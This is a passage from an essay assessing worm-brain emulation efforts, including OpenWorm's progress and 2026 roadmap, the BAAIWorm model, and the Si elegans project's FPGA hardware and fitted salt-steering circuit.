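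Timothy Busbice, an OpenWorm contributor, connected a program based on the worm's connectome to the sensors and motors of a Lego robot. The program was not an upload, because its connection strengths did not come from a real worm. A worm's motor neurons also control 95 muscles rather than wheels, so someone had to decide how the neurons' activity should turn a motor, and that decision shapes the robot's behavior as much as the wiring does.

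The same difficulty applies to the robot's successors. *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot Driven by the Neural Circuits* (2024) describes a simulated worm nervous system that steers a legged robot. OpenWorm's own robot is more like the animal, with nine jointed segments that bend from side to side, but the project uses it mainly for teaching and publicity.

### Was there really no significant progress?

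The 2018 papers support niconiconi's verdict on OpenWorm better than the 2015 interview does. In 2018, OpenWorm's leaders had a simulated body that crawled when someone supplied the rhythm, but they did not think it was ready for biologists to use.

In reply to the post, the LessWrong user delton137 pointed to later robot work at Johns Hopkins and to a workshop with Larson in June 2021. The Johns Hopkins work was progress on the worm, but not by OpenWorm. OpenWorm's team also presented a poster on the project's latest status that month at the main *C. elegans* conference. The workshop and the poster are evidence that the project was active, but neither amounts to a simulation that behaves like a worm.

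Shlizerman and Kim's *Dynamic Worm* (2019) was a better counterexample. In its model, the wiring of 279 neurons drove muscles and a body, and forces on the body altered the neurons' activity. Injecting current into sensory neurons and interneurons, or pushing on the body, produced typical worm movements. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes a later version, modWorm, which uses the complete connectome and lets researchers swap individual parts.

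An essayist in Asterisk, who is working on a separate worm simulation, wrote that OpenWorm had made no substantial progress in ten years towards a truly scientific simulation, and blamed the lack of data. Missing data explain why OpenWorm's neurons were unrealistic, but not why its simulated body sent no signals back to them. Shlizerman and Kim included such signals when the same data were missing.

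Peter McCluskey, another commenter, thought that OpenWorm's goals were too broad and that emulation was not the main one. The record supports this. By 2018 the project included databases, a sister project on how worm embryos develop, robots, and digital badges for volunteers who had learned skills such as version control. Its leaders hoped the finished platform would help people study mutants and test drugs. Larson's reason for simulating the body was to check whether the neurons were doing something sensible, but a detailed fluid simulator is a lot of work for that purpose when the neurons' activity is mostly made up.

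OpenWorm's breadth had some benefits too. Two months after niconiconi's post, *From decision to action* (2021) presented a model of a swimming frog tadpole whose body is simulated in Sibernetic. Other researchers have used c302 to produce training data for neural networks, according to *On collective behavior in C. elegans* (2025), but those networks learn to imitate c302, including the guesses about the worm that were built into it.

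### OpenWorm in 2026

OpenWorm is still active and now takes regular donations. It pays small stipends to junior researchers and has advertised a research post at University College London to work with Padraig Gleeson, who leads the work on c302. John White, who made the first map of the worm's wiring, has given the project his share of a Wiley Prize. Larson announced in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* that the money will go towards travel awards for students and newer wiring data for the project's online anatomy viewer.

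The recent releases that OpenWorm lists include an update to the whole simulation package and a toolbox that collects different versions of the connectome, any of which c302 can now use. Volunteers have also converted other groups' results into formats the simulation can read, including electrical recordings from a sensory neuron called ASH and detailed models of two other neurons. In 2011, Larson said the project would work this way, with real values replacing guesses as they came in. He also hoped that the simulation would guide what laboratories measured, but the updates contain no mention of an experiment that anyone did because OpenWorm needed the result.

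The simulated body has improved, and OpenWorm reports that it now matches filmed worms to within 15% in speed, wavelength and frequency. This is a proper test of the simulated muscles and fluid, but a body can pass it even if someone set its rhythm by hand.

A February roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026) goes from the present 302-neuron simulation, which it calls Phase 0, to all 959 cells. In Phase 3, the team would try to work out each neuron's ion channels from the genes it has switched on, which would give 128 distinct classes of neuron. OpenWorm's *Design Documents* rate this as the plan's highest scientific risk and recommend testing it early. Phase 4 would let the worm respond to touch, chemicals and temperature, and would add neuropeptides, the signalling proteins that the Princeton group found acting outside the wiring. Sarma and colleagues were already working on feedback from the skin in 2018,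 but it is now planned for Phase 4.

OpenWorm's *AI-Native Contributor Model* (2026) also lets AI agents, each with a human sponsor, review code, run tests and take on tasks, while people make the final decision about what goes into the software. This could help with tasks that wait months for a volunteer, but somebody still has to make the missing recordings of ion channels in a laboratory.

### BAAIWorm

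The most prominent recent model, BAAIWorm, comes from outside OpenWorm. Lei Ma's team at Peking University published it in December 2024 in *Nature Computational Science*, which put it on the cover. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes it as a data-driven model of how the worm's brain, body and environment interact. BAAIWorm therefore addresses the connection between sensing and moving that OpenWorm has left for Phase 4. The team has put the code online.

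*From small brains to smart machines* (2026), a review of what AI can borrow from the worm, suggests that a model combining brain, body and environment could replace some slow experiments on living animals. That would be safe only for questions on which researchers had already checked the model's neurons against real ones, because a model can easily produce lifelike movement without accurate neurons. In one recent demonstration, researchers connected a simulated worm connectome to a simulated fruit fly body and trained the combination to copy the leg movements of real flies, and it walked convincingly.

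## Si elegans: a worm nervous system built from chips

Si elegans, which niconiconi's post doesn't mention, had far more money than Nemaload. Its researchers wanted to build the worm's nervous system out of silicon (Si) chips, one for each neuron, and have the chips control a simulated body. According to Vicomtech's *Emulating the C. elegans nervous system*, the project ran from 1 April 2013 to 30 September 2016, six months longer than the planned three years.

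CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, lists contributions of about €2.7 million to five partners, well over twice what Dalrymple thought Nemaload needed. The Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa coordinated the project and worked on the links between chips. Researchers at the University of Ulster and Nottingham Trent University built the hardware, and Nottingham Trent received the largest share, about €1.2 million. The University of Galway developed tools for turning a neuron model into a chip's circuits. Vicomtech, a Spanish research centre, made the virtual worm and its surroundings.

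The partners had two aims, which CORDIS also records: to build a system that mimicked the worm accurately enough for realistic behaviour to emerge, and to produce a blueprint for computers that work more like brains. They planned to model a generic worm rather than upload a particular one.

### The design

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They can turn a neuron's equations into a circuit that computes them directly, whereas an ordinary processor has fixed circuits and follows a list of instructions. Most earlier projects had put many artificial neurons on each FPGA. In *Exploring Neural Principles with Si elegans, a Neuromimetic Representation of the Nematode*, Blau, Callaly and colleagues proposed using a whole chip for each neuron and admitted that this looked like a waste of hardware. They wanted room to model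 details such as chemical reactions inside the cell or how signals combine along its branches. A researcher could also replace one neuron's model without changing the other 301.

Each chip would handle signals in the same order as a neuron. Signals would arrive at a set of inputs, one for each synapse or gap junction. The chip would combine them using whichever neuron model the researcher had loaded, then send the result along an output line to every neuron the real cell connects to.

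The connections were the hardest part to engineer. In a network built on a single chip with a separate wire for each connection, the wiring typically takes up 90% of the space. Blau and colleagues preferred to send the signals between chips as light. Whenever a neuron was active, its light source would shine through a patterned mask onto only the detectors of the neurons it connects to. Together, the 302 masks would encode the connectome. Beams of light can cross without disturbing one another, so all the neurons could signal at once.

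Another 27 FPGAs would simulate the muscles, and one more would coordinate the rest. The muscles would pull on a soft simulated body in a "virtual arena", a software copy of a laboratory dish. As the body moved, the arena software would calculate what the worm touched or smelled and send this back to the sensory neurons. Outside researchers would use the system through a web portal, where they could choose neuron models, design an experiment and watch the result.

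### Why use hardware at all?

In a parallel machine, every neuron computes at the same time, so a large network takes hardly any longer to run than a small one. That matters for a brain with billions of neurons, but the worm has only 302. Updating every neuron and all 8,000 or so connections a thousand times a second takes about eight million updates a second, and an ordinary laptop can carry out billions of operations a second.

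Blau and colleagues also argued that simulating neurons one after another blurs the timing of their signals. Software can avoid this by calculating every neuron's next state from the network's current state before moving the simulated clock forward.

The better argument for hardware is that detailed neuron models need much more computation. Machado, Wade and McGinnity wrote in *Si elegans* that networks of biologically realistic neurons take prohibitively long to simulate. But modellers need measurements of the worm's neurons to make good use of that detail, and most of those measurements did not exist. The project's second aim, to produce a blueprint for brain-like computers, is a better reason to build the chips than emulating the worm.

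Researchers had already put parts of the worm into hardware. In the 1990s, the NemaSys group steered a robot using the rule by which worms follow a chemical, with light in place of the chemical. Engineers had built other networks with one neuron per FPGA, but Machado and colleagues thought theirs differed because users could choose and adjust the neuron models.

### What the team built

The first prototype had 16 neurons and used very simple neuron models. Machado and colleagues ran it for ten simulated seconds, first with radio links between the chips and then with wires. The results were identical, but the radio version took about 15 times as long because each transmission needed a delay of a tenth of a second. The prototype tested the electronics, and Machado and colleagues said its results had no biological meaning.

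Two weeks after the project ended, Petrushin, Ferrara and Blau (2016) described the final system in *The Si elegans project at the interface of experimental and computational Caenorhabditis*. Later papers describe how people used the system.

| Part | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 FPGAs, one each | 302 FPGAs, but the main published experiment simulated only a small circuit |
| Connections | Light between all neurons | Light for 20 neurons in the pharynx, Ethernet for 279 others |
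| Speed | Real time | Slower than real time |
| Body | Moves under the control of the nervous system | Neurons turned the head; a programmed rhythm drove the crawling |
| Portal | Open to researchers everywhere | Open, with 35 registered users in 2018 |

The team replaced the fixed masks with arrays of tiny movable mirrors so that researchers could change the wiring and see what happened. The mirrors were complicated and expensive, so the team used them only for the pharynx. The team left three neurons out of the wiring, two because they have no obvious synapses and one because it connects only to muscle.

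To keep the neurons synchronized, a controller waited until every chip had finished before it started the next step of simulated time. This solved the timing problem the same way ordinary software does, but the team had to give up the real-time operation they had wanted.

Costalago-Meruelo, Machado and colleagues (2018), in *Emulation of chemical stimulus triggered head movement in the C. elegans nematode*, report that computing the neurons and sending their signals took about 0.3 seconds, while exchanging data with the body simulation took up to two minutes, so faster neurons would have made little difference. The exchange was slow partly because a program had to convert every message from one format to another. The muscles updated every 50 milliseconds of simulated time. If each update needed its own two-minute exchange, simulating one second of the worm's life would have taken up to 40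 minutes.

Their neuron model also used only about 4% of a chip's logic and 11% of its multiplication blocks, so several neurons could have shared a chip. The unused capacity was meant for detailed models, but nobody had the data to write them.

The virtual arena was more advanced than the nervous system. In *Modeling Behavioral Experiment Interaction and Environmental Stimuli for a Synthetic C. elegans* (2017), Mujika, Leškovský and colleagues simulated touch, chemicals, temperature, electric shocks, light and the worm's sense of its own bending. They used each neuron's position in the body to determine its input. When the worm crawled from one chemical into another, a neuron in the head registered the change before one in the tail. When the left side of the head hit an obstacle, the neuron on that side received the stronger signal.

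These tests show that the arena sent sensible signals to the neurons, but not what the neurons did with them, because a programmed rhythm moved the worm. Mujika and colleagues wrote that checking whether the behaviour was realistic would take a full and realistic neural network, which was "currently not available".

### Turning towards salt

Costalago-Meruelo and colleagues went further and used simulated neurons to control steering. Worms that have learned to associate salt with food crawl towards salt. The group simulated a circuit of two salt-sensing neurons, ASEL and ASER, several interneurons, and the RMD motor neurons, which control muscles in the head and neck. They took the connections from the connectome but still needed a strength and a sign for every synapse.

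In their model, a signal arriving at a synapse produces this current in the receiving neuron:

I = g · e^(−t/τ) · (E − V)

Here t is the time since the signal arrived, and τ, set at 17 milliseconds, determines how fast the current fades. V is the neuron's voltage and g is the strength of the synapse. E is 0 millivolts for an exciting synapse and −80 for an inhibiting one. If the neuron is at −65 millivolts, E − V is +65 for an exciting synapse, so the current raises the voltage, and −15 for an inhibiting one, so the current lowers it.

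To find g and E for each synapse, the group used an evolutionary algorithm, a search that improves a set of candidate solutions by repeated random changes and selection:

1. The program creates a set of networks with random strengths and signs.
2. It stimulates ASEL or ASER in each network and calculates the current that reaches the muscles.
3. A network gains a point if current reaches the correct muscles. It loses a point if current reaches the wrong ones, or if the correct ones get none.
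4. The best network survives unchanged. In the others, strengths have a 50% chance of shifting by up to 0.1, and signs have a 50% chance of reversing.
5. The program repeats this for 1,000 generations.

The last rule in step 4 is odd because reversing a sign half the time makes it as random as a coin toss, whatever it was before. If the rule applied to each synapse separately, the search was guessing the signs again in every generation and keeping the best guess.

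It found a working network in which stimulating ASEL made muscles on the worm's back contract and stimulating ASER made muscles on its belly contract. Most of the synapses were excitatory, and a few inhibitory ones helped direct the signal to the correct side. Most synaptic strengths were below 0.08 millisiemens per square centimetre, and the strongest reached 0.16.

The group then put the worm in the arena with salt on one side and, in a second test, on the other. Both times it turned its head towards the salt. It could not crawl yet, because the circuit reached only the muscles at the front. The group added a central pattern generator, a program that sent a regular wave of contractions down the body. The circuit strengthened the contractions on the side nearer the salt, and the worm curved towards it while crawling forward.

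### Why the fit proves little

The objection to the Hiroshima group's fitted values applies here too, because many different networks can produce the same turn. If neuron A affects a muscle only through neuron B, and the two effects multiply, then strengths of 2 and 3 give a total effect of 6, but so do 1 and 6, or −2 and −3, where both signs are reversed. A real circuit has many more synapses, and even 20 have more than a million possible combinations of signs alone. The score depended only on whether current reached the correct muscles after each of two stimuli.

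The model also solved a different problem from the worm's. In the model, ASEL responded to salt on the left and ASER to salt on the right. A real worm crawls lying on its side, so its left and right sensory neurons sit one above the other, and neither is closer to salt on one side of its path. The worm has to notice whether the concentration rises or falls as it moves. Petrushin and colleagues credit the NemaSys researchers with working out in a 1999 paper how worms do this. The modelers knew that ASEL and ASER respond to changes in concentration, and called their version a simplifying assumption. They also knowingly used spiking neurons, unlike the worm's.

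Costalago-Meruelo and colleagues warned that parameters which reproduce a behaviour are not necessarily the real ones. Yet they call the values "realistic" in their conclusion, a claim the experiment cannot support. A fairer test would be to predict something the search had not used, such as how worms steer without one interneuron, and then remove that neuron from living worms. Researchers could also compare the fitted signs with the Princeton atlas, which covers the head.

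A larger search would have the same weakness. Petrushin and colleagues mention a 2015 study that used a genetic algorithm to train 3,680 synaptic weights to reproduce sequences of behaviour. Costalago-Meruelo and colleagues wrote that nobody had tuned the full connectome to respond realistically to even one stimulus, and called doing so a "herculean task".

### After the grant

Petrushin and colleagues compare their project with earlier simulations, going back to a 1991 model of crawling by Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös. They report that Nemaload's activities merged with OpenWorm in 2014, whereas Dalrymple wrote of having to cancel the project. They write that any simulation is "almost doomed" to begin with naive assumptions. Besides lacking the signs and strengths of the connections between neurons, researchers did not know how much detail a model needs before realistic behaviour appears.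 Neurons also behave differently from one worm to another, and depending on whether a worm is hungry or well fed.

They concluded that a simulation platform should be as flexible as possible to take in new findings. This is sensible, but the partners spent their money on a machine that could hold the missing measurements rather than on making those measurements. Petrushin and colleagues compared the platform to a personal computer of the 1970s because its usefulness would depend on what other people did with it.

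Few people made much use of the portal. *Web-Based Interfaces for Virtual C. elegans Neuron Model Definition, Network Configuration* (2018) reports that it was online and that "some emulations" had run on the hardware, which could handle only one at a time. Twelve of the people who tried the portal answered a survey. They found it attractive and easy to use, but thought researchers would want to see it tested together with the hardware. The developers agreed that daily scientific use would require sample models that behaved like real worms, and checks against living animals.

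The developers also published the portal's source code, so anyone can run the interface without the original website. Si elegans' *Web-based GUI Tools* doesn't include the FPGA emulation code, but its documentation suggests connecting the interface to an ordinary software simulator instead.
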